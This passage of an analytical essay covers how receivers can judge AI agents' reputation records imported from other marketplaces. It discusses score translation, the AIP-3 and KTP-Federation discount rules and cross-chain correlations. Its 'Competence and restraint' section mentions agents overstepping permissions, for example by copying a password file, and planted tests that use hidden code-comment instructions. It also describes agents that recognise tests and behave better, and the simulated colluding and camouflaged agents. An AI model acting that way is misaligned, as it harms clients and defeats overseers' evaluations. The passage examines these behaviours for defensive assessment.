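*Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) proposes learning an adviser's evaluation function, which gives the probability of each rating for each actual result. The buyer learns this function from sellers it already knows. In the paper's example, the buyer has made ten purchases from one seller, who delivered nine on time and one late. An adviser reports nine unsatisfactory purchases and one satisfactory one from the same seller. The buyer learns that "unsatisfactory" from this adviser usually means "on time". When the adviser then praises a seller the buyer doesn't know, the buyer infers that this seller is usually late.

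The reversed ratings could come from a lie or from different priorities, but the buyer can use them either way as long as the adviser is consistent.

An issuer is more likely to be lenient than to reverse its ratings, and the same reasoning applies. Suppose it passes 98% of sound reviews but also 70% of reviews that miss a fault. If p is the true share of sound reviews, the pass rate is

0.98p + 0.70(1 − p).

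Setting this equal to 0.94 gives p ≈ 0.86, so the agent's real success rate is probably nearer 86% than 94%. That is still above the threshold, but one more failure on the record would have lowered the estimate to 79%. Under lenient grading, a small difference in pass rates can correspond to a large difference in quality.

The receiver must also estimate the 98% and 70%. If it regrades 100 old reviews and finds 86 sound ones, only 14 remain to show how the issuer grades a review that missed a fault. With so few, chance could easily shift the 70% by 12 points either way, which would put the translated score anywhere between 75% and 90%. More graded examples of bad work would narrow that range, but a marketplace of good agents produces few of them.

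Regan and colleagues tested their method in a simulated market with 11 known sellers, 11 unknown ones and 20 advisers. They compared it with two systems that discount or discard suspicious ratings. As more advisers reported the opposite of what they had seen, the errors of both systems grew, but the new method's didn't. When advisers' ratings were noisy, the new method did no better than the others. An exact opposite is the easiest distortion to learn, so the simulation shows the method at its best. The method would also fail with an issuer that grades honestly except when its friends apply.

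### Designs that keep the context

Scores need translation because issuers compress their records into them and leave out the context. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, May 2026) proposes a framework for software-work marketplaces that keeps the context by storing a separate entry for each verified task. Each entry records the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, how the work was checked and how strong the check was. An "integrity" field records later disputes, reversals and penalties.

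The framework ranks checks by strength but does not measure how strong each one is. Automated tests rank above static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, and adversarial review by an expert ranks above both. The framework then builds a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, giving more weight to recent and strongly checked results.

In the paper's example, agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. It has also done ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts judged 85% of the audits successful. For an audit of financial software that handles $10 million, the framework leaves out the debugging records and ranks β higher.

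Under the beta model, a receiver that counts α's debugging tasks as audits gets an estimate of about 0.91 for α. Counting only β's audits gives about 0.79 for β, so pooling the tasks would favour the wrong agent. β also falls just short of the 0.8 bar used here. The paper prefers β as the better-supported agent, but that doesn't settle whether either agent is good enough.

Separate cards also make each history shorter. An agent with fifty tasks spread evenly over five types of work has ten tasks on each card. Ignoring an agent's debugging record when judging its auditing is safe if the record reveals nothing about auditing, but it wastes evidence if the two skills are related. Chishti and colleagues present a design without any experiment, and they list as open problems a common vocabulary for checks and a way to measure how strong each check is.

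AIP-3 keeps much less. Besides the counts, the percentile and the Elo rating of 1420, the sample attestation gives the agent's total earnings, its types of work, when it was last active and when the attestation expires. The agent earned $312.50 over 47 completed tasks, or about $6.65 per task, so a receiver that maintains payment software should ask how carefully anyone checked such cheap work. The types of work are code review and token scanning, but the attestation doesn't show how the 47 successes and 3 failures were split between them.

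The draft's rule for importing a score uses only the Elo rating, adjusted for the issuer and the age of the file. An Elo rating is relative to the pool where the agent earned it, so 1420 on one server may correspond to 1300 or 1500 on another. Discounting the imported score lowers it but doesn't correct for the difference between the pools.

### Raw evidence or a summary

A receiver that has the original work can grade it by its own standard instead of translating someone else's. AIP-3 makes this partly possible with settlement receipts. Each receipt is a signed document that identifies a single task, the agent and the payment, and includes a digital fingerprint of the submitted work. If the agent also hands over the work, the receiver can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same file, then grade it again.

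However, receipts alone can make an agent's record look better than it is. Servers issue them only for submissions they have accepted, and the agents keep them. The code-review agent could present its 47 receipts without disclosing its three failures. Even a receipt with the status "failed" means only that a payment didn't go through. The receiver therefore also needs the issuer's signed totals, which show how many attempts the agent made.

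Regrading fifty reviews at half an hour each takes 25 hours. For a single applicant, the retest from the previous section is usually a better use of that time because it measures the current version. Regrading old work is worthwhile when many agents will come from the same marketplace, because the receiver can apply what it learns about the issuer's grading to all of them.

Privacy is often the larger obstacle. Code reviews contain clients' code, and Chishti and colleagues note that companies with closed-source software may not let outside verifiers see it. Cryptographic proofs can establish facts about hidden work but take considerable computing power. Adding random noise to protect clients weakens the evidence.

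Details can expose people even when the work itself isn't shared. *Privacy issues with sharing and computing reputation across communities* describes how information that someone discloses in one community can reduce their privacy in another. Gal-Oz and colleagues propose an intermediary that identifies each member by a different pseudonym in every community. Members and communities set limits on what it may pass on, and the strictest limit applies. The receiver always gets at least a single score, but under strict limits it gets that score without context.

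Counts grouped by type of task and method of checking are a reasonable compromise. They are easy to send and don't reveal the work, although the issuer should merge very small groups because a count of one can identify a client. Koster and colleagues point out that when parties will share only ratings, an average correction is the best translation available. With grouped counts, the receiver can at least correct each group separately.

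### The minimum record

The table lists the minimum a record should contain, in addition to the signature and the details of the agent's version and operator. It compares this minimum with AIP-3's sample attestation and the entries in AgentReputation.

| What the record should give | AIP-3 sample | AgentReputation entries |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, successes and failures for each type of task | Totals, with a list of types | Task and outcome |
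| Difficulty of the tasks | No | No separate field |
| Stakes, such as the usual payment | Total earnings | No separate field |
| Human supervision or help | No | No separate field |
| Who judged success, and how | No | Method and strength of the check |
| Average and spread for other agents on the same work | Percentile only | No |
| Dates of the tasks | Date last active | Time of each entry |
| Disputed, reversed and abandoned tasks | Disputed tasks only | Disputes, reversals and penalties |

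The receiver can test whether a missing item matters by trying its best and worst plausible values. Suppose only 20 of the code-review agent's fifty tasks were code reviews. If all three failures were token scans, the estimate from reviews alone is (6 + 20) / (10 + 20), or 0.87. If all three were reviews, it is (6 + 17) / (10 + 20), or 0.77. The bar of 0.8 falls between them, so the receiver should ask the issuer for the breakdown before deciding.

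## Judge whether the old record predicts conduct in the new environment

Even a correctly translated score describes work done in another environment. Without the code-review agent's record, the receiver would forecast 60% success in the new environment, as it does for every newcomer. The record of 47 completed and 3 failed tasks is useful only to the extent that it makes this forecast more accurate.

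Percentile conversion put the agent at about 75%, but only on the assumption that agents rank in the same order in both environments. The correlation between old scores and local success rates measures how far that is true. It is 1 if the old order repeats exactly and 0 if the old scores carry no information. If newcomers' true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and both sets of scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best forecast in per cent is

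60 + 15 × r × z.

Here r is the correlation and z is how many standard deviations the agent's old score is above the average. An agent at the 84th percentile has a z of about 1, and one at the 98th has a z of about 2. The typical error in the table is the standard deviation of agents' true rates around the forecast.

| Correlation (r) | Forecast at the 84th percentile | Forecast at the 98th percentile | Typical error |
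|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.3 | 64.5% | 69% | 14.3 points |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 75% | 13 points |
| 0.7 | 70.5% | 81% | 10.7 points |
| 0.9 | 73.5% | 87% | 6.5 points |

An old record that has a correlation of r with an agent's success rate in the new environment removes a share r² of the squared error in the forecast. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes a quarter of it, which lowers the typical error only from 15 points to 13. For an agent whose old record is at the 84th percentile, the forecast stays below the 80% bar even if the correlation is perfect. At the 98th percentile, the forecast exceeds the bar once the correlation is above about 0.67.

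The receiver can't estimate the correlation from one applicant's record, because it needs data on many agents with results in both environments. Until it has that data, it has to reason about why the two environments might produce different results.

### Which differences break the forecast

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when a finding from one population holds in another, which they call transportability. They focus mainly on experiments, such as a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York. They observe that researchers usually list threats to such a transfer but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it.

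In their selection diagrams, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a square marks every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving out a square is a claim that the mechanism producing that variable is the same in both. If every variable needs a square, the two populations share no mechanisms and the old findings don't help.

A simple diagram for the code-review agent has arrows running to the quality of the review from three causes: the agent's configuration, the difficulty of the task, and working conditions such as tools, documentation and human help. Another arrow runs from quality to the grader's verdict, and the verdicts make up the record. The receiver then draws a square wherever its own environment may differ from the old one.

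A square at task difficulty is usually harmless if the record separates easy tasks from hard ones. In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, the Los Angeles trial measures the treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z.

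The left side is the chance of outcome y in New York when doctors give treatment x. The right side contains the chance of that outcome in Los Angeles at age z and the share of New Yorkers who are that age. The asterisk marks New York.

The same arithmetic works for tasks, as in the case where the agent got all 45 routine reviews right but only two of the five hard ones. If 40% of the tasks in the new environment are hard, the forecast is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 40%, or 76%. The forecast falls below the bar if more than a third of the tasks are hard. The weak point is the agent's 40% success rate on hard tasks, which is based on five tasks and has a standard error of about 22 points, so the 76% could easily be off by 9 points.

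If the two environments differ only in how the grader reaches a verdict, the receiver needs to translate the score, but the agent's real quality is the same. A difference in the quality of the agent's reviews is more damaging, because the same agent then does better or worse on the same kind of task in the new environment. For example, the new codebase may follow unwritten conventions that no outsider could know. Reweighting old results can't correct for that, so the receiver needs local results.

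The receiver must also be careful about which variable it adjusts for. Pearl and Bareinboim's second example replaces age, which nobody has measured, with language skill, which tends to rise with age but has no effect on the treatment. If New Yorkers score higher on language because they are older, the difference matters, but if they score higher because they learn languages younger, the researchers should ignore it. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right from data on language skill, treatment and outcome, because the same figures are consistent with both.

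For tasks, price can play the same role as language skill. The code-review agent earned about $6.65 per task, and the new environment might pay $20. The higher price could mean harder work or just richer clients. If the clients are just richer, adjusting for price would make the prediction worse, because a $20 task was probably hard in the old marketplace but may be routine in the new environment. The receiver has to look at some of the tasks to find out which it is.

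The third example involves an intermediate step between cause and effect, such as cholesterol between a drug and heart disease. Researchers can keep the old results for each cholesterol level and measure only how cholesterol responds to the drug in the new population, which is much easier than waiting for heart attacks. For a code reviewer, the intermediate step might be finding the relevant documentation. Suppose the agent found it in 45 of its 50 tasks and succeeded in 44 of those, but in only three of the other five. If it finds documentation for half the tasks in the new environment, the forecast success rate is 0.5 × 44/45 + 0.5 × 3/5, or 79%.

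Counting the documents an agent finds saves the receiver from grading every review, but it works only if documentation is as useful in the new environment as in the old. Tasks without documentation may also be harder for other reasons. Pearl and Bareinboim note that once a measure like cholesterol becomes an accepted stand-in for health, companies look for ways to change it directly. Similarly, an operator who knows that receivers count documents found can make an agent open more files without reading them any better.

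A trial assigns treatment at random, so it doesn't matter if people in one city are keener to seek it, but a marketplace doesn't assign tasks to agents at random. If the agent could decline work it expected to fail, its 94% covers only the tasks it chose, and a receiver that doesn't let it decline tasks should expect a lower rate. Sorting the record by type of task fixes this only if the agent chose by type. An agent that looked at each code change before accepting it may have avoided the hard ones within every type.

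Pearl and Bareinboim assume that someone already knows where the two environments differ. They are also deliberately cautious, allowing any variable to change the effect of any other. A receiver who is willing to make stronger assumptions can use more of the old record. For instance, if the new environment lowers every agent's success rate by the same 18 points, the receiver can subtract 18 points from each old rate and keep the old ranking. The receiver needs to check that the drop is uniform by comparing agents that have records in both environments.

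### Freelancers who change job category

Freelancers often move between kinds of work, so their ratings give some idea of how much a change of task matters. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, studied over a million completed tasks on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work. They assumed that each worker has a separate, hidden level of quality in each job category. Their models estimate this quality from the worker's own ratings and those of people with similar work histories. If good web designers are usually good graphic designers, a worker's high ratings for web design raise the predicted quality of their graphic design.

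Two of Kokkodis and Ipeirotis's models treat a worker's quality as fixed, and a more elaborate one lets it change over time. The models' predictions were up to 25% more accurate than those of baselines that used feedback alone. The models also did significantly better than collaborative filtering, which online shops commonly use for recommendations. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis conclude that a marketplace should show a different reputation score for each kind of job a worker applies for.

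The 25% is a best case relative to ordinary feedback scores. It indicates that the job category matters, but it doesn't measure how much better a record from another category is than no record at all. The workers also stayed on one platform, with one identity and one rating system. Predictions would probably be worse on another platform, where grading and working conditions differ too.

Client ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Kokkodis notes in *Dynamic, Multi-dimensional, and Skillset-specific Reputation Systems for Online Work* that reputation scores tend to be too positive and that existing systems don't separate a worker's different skills. When nearly everyone has five stars, a method can predict ratings well without distinguishing good workers from mediocre ones.

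A receiver could adapt the approach to agents by learning from earlier arrivals how success at one task, such as token scanning, relates to success at another, such as code review. Many agents may run on the same few models, so the method would need to avoid counting a hundred agents as a hundred independent cases. It would also need to allow for sudden changes, because an agent can change overnight when its operator replaces the model. A method designed for people's skills, which usually change gradually, would be slow to detect this.

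Dark-web drug markets come closer to a real change of environment. They rarely last more than a year, and their sellers then have to move. Those who keep their names, using cryptographic keys to prove who they are, are mostly the successful ones. They do better in the new market than sellers who arrive without a history. But sales reflect buyers' confidence as well as sellers' conduct, so a well-known name attracts customers even if the goods are no better than a newcomer's. Sellers with poor records may also have dropped their old names. This advantage is therefore good evidence that buyers use old reputations, but much weaker evidence that those reputations predict conduct in the new market.

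### How people respond to imported ratings

Experiments on portable reputation mostly measure whether people believe an imported rating. Hesse, Teubner and Adam (2021), in *In Stars We Trust*, asked 493 people to judge a host on Happystay, an invented accommodation site. Each participant saw one host, who had a rating from Happystay, a rating imported from another platform, both or neither. The ratings ranged from one to five stars, and the researchers scored trust from 0 to 1.

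When participants saw only one rating, each Happystay star raised trust by 0.128 and each imported star raised it by 0.116, about 91% as much. Hosts without a rating scored 0.35 on average, and importing a rating helped them only if it was above about 2.9 stars. That threshold is rough because only 24 participants saw a host without ratings.

Hosts who already had local ratings needed higher imported ratings to gain trust. In the fitted model, the imported rating had to exceed about 4.1 for a host with four local stars and about 4.6 for a host with five. An imported rating that helps a newcomer can therefore reduce trust later, which gives operators another reason to be selective about the records they present.

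In *The duality of reputation portability*, Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024) had 239 participants choose among four freelancers and varied how many local and imported ratings each freelancer had. More imported ratings increased demand, but only about 35% as much as local ones. The researchers warn that portable ratings could concentrate work among people who are already successful.

Neither 0.91 nor 0.35 is suitable as a receiver's trust factor. 0.91 comes from comparing the effect of stars on trust, and 0.35 from comparing the effect of rating counts on demand, which partly explains why they are so far apart. More importantly, neither study could check whether the trust was justified. Nobody stayed with a Happystay host, so there were no stays to compare with the ratings.

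People do make some allowance for differences between platforms. The Berlin School of Economics summarises an experiment in which Timm Teubner, Marc Adam and Florian Hawlitschek found that the effect of an imported rating depends on how similar the two platforms are. Tran Nhat and colleagues add that importing even a high eBay rating to Uber can reduce trust. Corten, Kas and colleagues tested 180 real clients of five gig-work platforms in *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (2023). Tran Nhat and colleagues report that imported ratings increased trust in that experiment only if they came from the same type of job and the worker had no local ratings.

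These reactions are sensible, and they agree with Kokkodis and Ipeirotis's finding that the category of work matters. But people can judge only the similarity they can see. Two platforms may both offer code review while one handles mostly small fixes and the other handles security patches. Hesse and colleagues also found in a survey that people imagine much the same spread of ratings across various platforms, with an average correlation of 0.93. If the real spreads differ, people will misread imported ratings without noticing.

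Hesse, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Gazing at the Stars*, found that imported ratings made participants more willing to buy, but that a wide gap between imported and local ratings made them less willing. A receiver can use such gaps to judge the old scores. If many agents show a gap, the old scores are poor predictors, but if only one does, the likelier explanations are a change in the agent, an unusual set of tasks or bad luck.

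Evidence from a working marketplace is less encouraging about what imported ratings achieve. *Takeaway Trust* combines a consumer survey with data on sellers at an e-commerce site. It reports that consumers generally welcome imported ratings but that nobody has yet found an adequate way to display them. Display matters much more to a receiver that lets its clients choose the agent than to one that uses a formula.

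### The same agent on two blockchains

The ERC-8004 registries allow a direct comparison of AI agents' reputations on different chains. Xiong and colleagues took agents that declare identities on two chains and have feedback on both, ranked them by average score on each chain, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. This measure depends only on the order of the agents and is 1 if both chains rank them identically.

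| Chains | Agents | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain and Base | 159 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Ethereum and Base | 28 | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.49 |

The ranges are a standard approximation based on the number of agents. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. But with only 28 agents, the Ethereum figure is still consistent with a correlation of 0.4, which would make an old record moderately useful. Only two agents had feedback on both Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, too few for any comparison.

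The scores are too poor to show that agents behave differently on different chains. On BNB Smart Chain, nearly all the agents in the comparison scored between 90 and 100, while the same agents ranged from 40 to 100 on Base. An agent with 96 and one with 94 may differ only in which reviewers they got. Spearman's method still ranks one above the other, so much of the order on BNB Smart Chain could be chance.

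Fake feedback also makes an old record less reliable as a predictor. Xiong and colleagues flagged 96.3% of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain, 92.6% on Base and 41.4% on Ethereum as coming from Sybil identities, which are accounts that pose as independent reviewers but belong to one party.

A rough calculation shows how much this could hide. If only a fraction of the variation in each score reflects the agent's work and the rest is noise, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two fractions. If those fractions equaled the shares of unflagged feedback, about 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 7% on Base, a perfect correlation between agents' real performance on the two chains would appear as √(0.04 × 0.07), or about 0.05. The match with the study's figure is a coincidence, because a share of records isn't the same as a share of variation, and the flagged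 shares cover all rated agents, not just these 159. Still, a true correlation anywhere from 0 to 1 could produce a result like the study's.

Fake feedback can also raise a correlation. If one group of accounts praised the same agents on both chains, the two rankings would agree perfectly however the agents behaved. A high correlation would therefore be no better as evidence unless someone had checked the feedback. The mixed scales and unverified identity links described earlier weaken the comparison further.

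An average score from these registries has not been shown to predict an agent's score on another chain, so it gives a receiver no reason to move its forecast from 60%. A private marketplace that grades each task and keeps out fake reviews could have a much more useful record, and the ERC-8004 results aren't evidence against that.

Simulations can test the scoring method without these problems, but they usually start from an assumption about whether a record transfers. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. In its simulation, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average, but each of those agents had a fixed chance of answering correctly, whoever asked. The simulation therefore shows that the scores can recover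 a constant success rate, but it doesn't test whether the rate stays constant in a new environment, which a receiver needs to know.

Other agents in the simulation behave differently depending on the client or the time. Colluding agents answer correctly only for members of their own group, so a record built inside the group is useless to an outsider. Camouflaged agents answer correctly for a while, then always answer wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period, but only after they had changed.

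Chard and colleagues also distinguish records of an agent's own work from observations about shared resources. They expect the first to transfer poorly if the work is task-specific, and the second to transfer well. For example, a report that a certain database returns outdated figures is useful to anyone who queries it. They don't measure the difference, but it is a sensible distinction for a receiver to make. The old marketplace's finding that the code-review agent can't read a certain file format will probably hold in the new environment, even if the agent's 94% figure doesn't.

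### Competence and restraint

A record can be evidence of competence, the ability to do the task, and of restraint, which means keeping to permissions and being honest when the agent could do otherwise. There are good reasons to expect competence to carry over better than restraint, though none of the studies above tests this.

One reason is that every code review tests competence, but a task tests restraint only if the agent has a chance to overstep. If all fifty tasks offered such a chance and the agent never took it, the receiver can be 95% confident that it oversteps less than 5.8% of the time when it has the chance. If only five tasks did, the limit rises to 45%. An agent that could only comment on code had no chance to make unauthorised changes, so its clean record is no evidence that it would refrain from making them.

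Breaches are also harder to notice than failures. A client may soon find out that a review missed a fault, but may never learn that the agent copied a password file. If clients notice one breach in four, a clean record over fifty opportunities is compatible with a breach rate as high as 23%.

Yet the standard for restraint is often much higher. If a breach does 1,000 times as much harm as a successful task does good, the agent is worth admitting only if its chance of a breach is below about 0.1% per task. Showing that with 95% confidence takes around 3,000 opportunities to commit a breach, with none committed. Few agents will arrive with that many, so for high-stakes permissions a breach in the old record is cause for concern, but a clean record isn't enough to show that the agent is safe.

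Restraint may also depend more on the surroundings. Moving an agent is likely to change what it can reach, what its instructions reward, how closely people watch it and how hard users push. The diagram therefore has more causes, and more of them need squares. Kang and colleagues found that compliance under pressure can change with the model, which gives this view some indirect support, although they changed the model and not the environment.

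Competence may not always carry over better than restraint. An agent that reviews Python very well may be poor at a rarer programming language. A habit of asking before deleting anything might come from the model's training and appear in every environment. And if the receiver's own systems prevent an agent from changing code, the agent's restraint in that respect hardly matters. It is safer to forecast competence and restraint separately than to apply a fixed rule about which carries over better.

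The retest on 20 past code changes measures whether the agent finds faults, but gives it no reason to overstep its authority. The receiver could add situations that call for restraint, such as a password that looks valid but isn't needed for the task, or an instruction hidden in a code comment, and record what the agent does. An agent might recognise such a test and behave better than it would at work, so the test situations should resemble ordinary tasks as closely as possible.

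The receiver can check whether an agent performs differently in the test and in live work by having the people who graded the test grade a random sample of live tasks by the same standard. If the agent gets 38 of 40 tasks right in the test and 32 of 40 at work, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, which is enough to suspect that the test overstates how well the agent performs at work. The agent may have recognised the test, but it is equally possible that the test tasks were easier.

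### Measuring what a record is worth

A receiver that already has some agents from the old marketplace can measure the value of its records directly. It needs each agent's old success rate and the results of its local tasks, for the same version of the agent. It then fits a straight line to these pairs:

expected local success rate = a + b × old success rate.

The slope b is how many points local success rises, on average, with each extra point on the old record. If b is zero, the old record doesn't predict local success, and the receiver should keep using the 60%.

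Suppose 40 agents have worked in both environments, each with about fifty old tasks and 20 local ones. Their old success rates average 86%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and their local rates average 60%. Suppose also that regressing local rates on old rates gives a slope of 0.94. The code-review agent's old success rate of 94% is 8 points above the average, so its forecast local rate is 60 + 0.94 × 8, or about 67.5%.

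With true local rates spread by 15 points, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The agent's own rate could still easily be 13 points above or below the forecast. The chance that its true success rate is above 80% is now about one in six, compared with about one in twelve for an unknown newcomer. The record is useful, but it doesn't justify admission on its own. Counting all fifty tasks as local gave an estimate of 88%, so in this case full credit would overstate the agent's expected success rate by about 20 points.

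With 40 agents, the slope's 95% range is roughly 0.3 to 1.6, which puts the average local rate for agents with this record between about 60% and 75%. With nine agents, the range would include zero, and the receiver couldn't tell whether the record had any value. The receiver therefore needs at least a few dozen agents, as it does for translating scores.

A useful record can look worthless if the receiver judges the line by how well it predicts single tasks. If the receiver forecasts 60% for every task, the average squared error is 0.24. Using the record lowers the error to about 0.234. Most of the error comes from the ordinary uncertainty of single tasks, so even knowing every agent's true success rate would only lower it to about 0.218. Using the record therefore achieves a quarter of the possible reduction, which matches the r² of 0.25 for a correlation of 0.5.

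Several mistakes can make the slope misleading:

- **Easier work for favoured agents.** If staff give agents with good records the easier tasks, the old record will seem to predict success. Assigning comparable tasks at random prevents this, for the same reason that randomisation helps in Pearl and Bareinboim's trials.
- **Graders who know the record.** Imported stars raised trust in the Happystay experiment, and they could raise a grader's marks in the same way. Graders shouldn't see the old record.
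- **Admitting only the best.** If all the shared agents scored above 90% in the old marketplace, there is little variation to learn from. Reducing the spread of old scores from 8 points to 3 would almost triple the uncertainty of the slope. A few low-risk tasks for agents with weaker records would help.
- **Crediting the record with something else.** If agents on one model do well everywhere, the old record may only reveal which model an agent uses. Adding the model to the regression shows what the record contributes beyond that.
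- **Testing on the same agents.** A line always fits the agents that produced it better than it fits new ones. The receiver should fit it to some agents and check its forecasts on the others, or on later arrivals.

A straight line can also forecast success rates above 100%. Logistic regression avoids this by modeling the odds of success, and it can treat each local task as a separate observation. The receiver can also easily add task type to the model to find out whether old code reviews predict local code reviews better than old token scans do. Each issuer needs its own slope because a careful marketplace and a careless one may both give an agent 94%.

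The method works much better for competence than for restraint. Forty agents with 20 tasks each give 800 results. If one task in 200 involves a breach, the receiver has only four breaches, far too few to show whether agents with clean records commit fewer. To find out, it would need to pool years of incidents or compare old records with behaviour in planted tests. Until then, a measured slope for successful reviews is no reason to give an agent broader permissions.

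## Set the discount

If the receiver decides to give the code-review agent some credit for its 47 completed and 3 failed tasks, it needs a number for how much. The two draft schemes that specify one, KTP-Federation and AIP-3, both discount the agent's score. A receiver can instead discount the evidence behind the score by counting each outside task as a fraction of a local one. The two methods can put the same agent on opposite sides of the 0.8 bar.

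### KTP-Federation's trust factor

Under *KTP-Federation*, the receiver multiplies a visiting agent's score by the trust factor in its contract with the agent's old environment. An agent with a score of 85 and a factor of 0.8 arrives with 85 × 0.8 = 68. The draft sorts factors into bands:

| Trust factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Full trust, as for the receiver's own agents |
| 0.8 to 0.99 | High trust, for a close partner |
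| 0.5 to 0.79 | Moderate trust, for a known environment |
| 0.3 to 0.49 | Low trust, for a minimal relationship |
| Below 0.3 | Very low trust, for an untrusted environment |
| 0 | No trust, as if there were no agreement |

These bands describe how close two organisations are, which may have little to do with how well an agent's record in one predicts its conduct in the other. In a sample agreement for a university, a research partner gets 0.95, another member of its consortium 0.90 and a start-up from its incubator 0.70. The same factor also applies in both directions unless the parties negotiate otherwise. But if experts grade the work in one environment and work in the other only has to pass an automated test, the first one's records are probably more useful to the second than the second's are to the first.

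The contract can let the factor change with the conduct of the partner's agents. The receiver then multiplies the base factor by a behaviour modifier:

modifier = 1 − (negative events × penalty) + (positive events × bonus).

The result stays between half the base factor and the full base factor (0.4 to 0.8 for a base factor of 0.8), so good conduct can only make up for bad conduct. The draft doesn't include suggested values for the penalty and the bonus, or a period over which events count. It also uses the number of events, though a rate would be fairer. With a penalty of 0.05 per incident and no bonus, ten incidents halve the factor, whether the partner has sent 20 agents or 2,000.

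The factor also decays, typically by 1% for each day without activity between the two environments. After 90 idle days, about 40% of it remains (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so a factor of 0.8 falls to 0.32. A successful crossing by any agent, a co-signed attestation or a renewal of the contract resets the decay.

The decay therefore depends on how long it has been since any agent crossed between the two environments, not on the age of the applicant's record. If another agent crossed yesterday, the code-review agent's three-year-old score would count at the full factor. If no agent had crossed for three months, a score from last week would lose 60% of its value.

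### What the floors do when a partner's agents misbehave

A contract may set a floor for the factor. The draft gives typical floors of 0.5 for an agreement between two environments, 0.8 for a federation built around a central hub and 0.3 for a mesh of many separate partnerships. The receiver uses the calculated factor or the floor, whichever is larger. This is reasonable when a partner has merely been idle, because a lack of traffic shouldn't count heavily against its next agent.

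The floor also cancels part of the penalty for bad conduct. The table shows what happens when a partner's agents behave badly enough to bring the modifier to its lowest value.

| Agreement | Base factor | After the penalty | Floor | Factor used | A score of 85 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two environments | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| Hub, full member | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 68 |
| Hub, subsidiary | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 68 |
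| Mesh | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 29.75 |

The subsidiary, which comes from the draft's own example of a hub, loses nothing however its agents behave.

According to the draft, a factor below the floor signals a problem that needs human attention. But the factor in use never goes below the floor, so somebody has to monitor the calculated factor. The receiver can also renegotiate, as in an example where a security incident lowers the factor from 0.85 to 0.70, or cut off all traffic in an emergency. A simpler remedy would be to apply the floor only to the decay, then multiply by the behaviour modifier. The misbehaving partner in the two-environment agreement would then have a factor of 0.4, while an idle but well-behaved one would keep 0.5.

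### AIP-3's discount

AIGEN Protocol's AIP-3 draft discounts only the part of a rating that lies above a newcomer's level, which is 1000 in its example:

starting rating = 1000 + (old rating − 1000) × trust factor × freshness.

Freshness falls in a straight line from 1, when the issuer signs the file, to 0 after 90 days. The sample agent has a rating of 1420. With the default trust factor of 0.5 and a file that is 30 days old, it starts at

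1000 + 420 × 0.5 × 0.667 = 1140.

If the receiver doesn't trust the issuer at all, or the file has expired, the agent starts at 1000 like any other newcomer. Doubt about the issuer never puts the agent below that starting point.

AIGEN Protocol keeps the files short-lived because agents' abilities change faster than people's credentials. But freshness depends on the date of the file, so an agent that last worked a year ago can appear fresh by requesting a new one. The date the agent was last active, which is also in the file, would be a better basis for the discount. The formula also leaves out the length of the record, so a rating of 1420 becomes 1140 whether the agent earned it over 5 tasks or 500.

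The numbers in both drafts come from negotiation or from a default. Under *KTP-Federation*, the parties settle the factor through proposals, counter-proposals and legal review. Under AIP-3, each server chooses its own factor and must publish it, and the project's list of trusted issuers gives the project's own server a factor of 1.0. Neither draft tests these numbers, and it seems no one has published a comparison of scores discounted in either way with the agents' later results.

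### Why multiplying a success rate goes wrong

If the receiver multiplies the code-review agent's success rate by a trust factor of 0.5, it gets 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47. It assumes 0.60 for an agent it knows nothing about, so it would expect less from an agent with 47 recorded successes than from an unknown one, although nothing in the record suggests that the agent fails half its tasks. The receiver doubts the issuer, but multiplying lowers its estimate of the agent. An operator who knew the rule would hide the record and apply as a newcomer.

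Even a perfect record would come out at 0.5. The code-review agent needs a factor above 0.64 to do better than a newcomer and above 0.85 to pass the bar. With a factor of 0, which AIP-3 gives to unknown issuers, the receiver would predict that the agent always fails.

The result also depends on whether the issuer reports successes or failures. Applying the same factor of 0.5 to a 94% success rate gives 47%, but applying it to the equivalent 6% failure rate gives 3%, so the receiver expects 97% success. A sound way of handling doubt would give the same result for both.

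Multiplication is still defensible when the score is a level of permission and newcomers start at zero. If a score of 68 lets an agent spend $68 without approval, any score above zero leaves it better off than a newcomer. Multiplication is then the same as AIP-3's rule with the newcomer's level set to 0. It fits *KTP-Federation* fairly well, because its scores determine what an agent may do and the draft says that agents without a federation rebuild trust from zero.

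The receiver has to check that newcomers start at zero. If they start at 40, an agent with a score of 70 from a partner with a factor of 0.5 would arrive with 70 × 0.5 = 35, and its operator would do better to conceal where it came from. Shrinking the score towards 40 instead gives 40 + (70 − 40) × 0.5 = 55.

### Discount the evidence instead

The receiver can leave the agent's success rate alone and reduce the number of tasks behind it. The evidence weight, w, is the fraction of a local task that each outside task counts for. The 47 successes then count as 47w and the 3 failures as 3w. Adding these to the 6 imagined successes and 4 imagined failures that represent a typical newcomer gives

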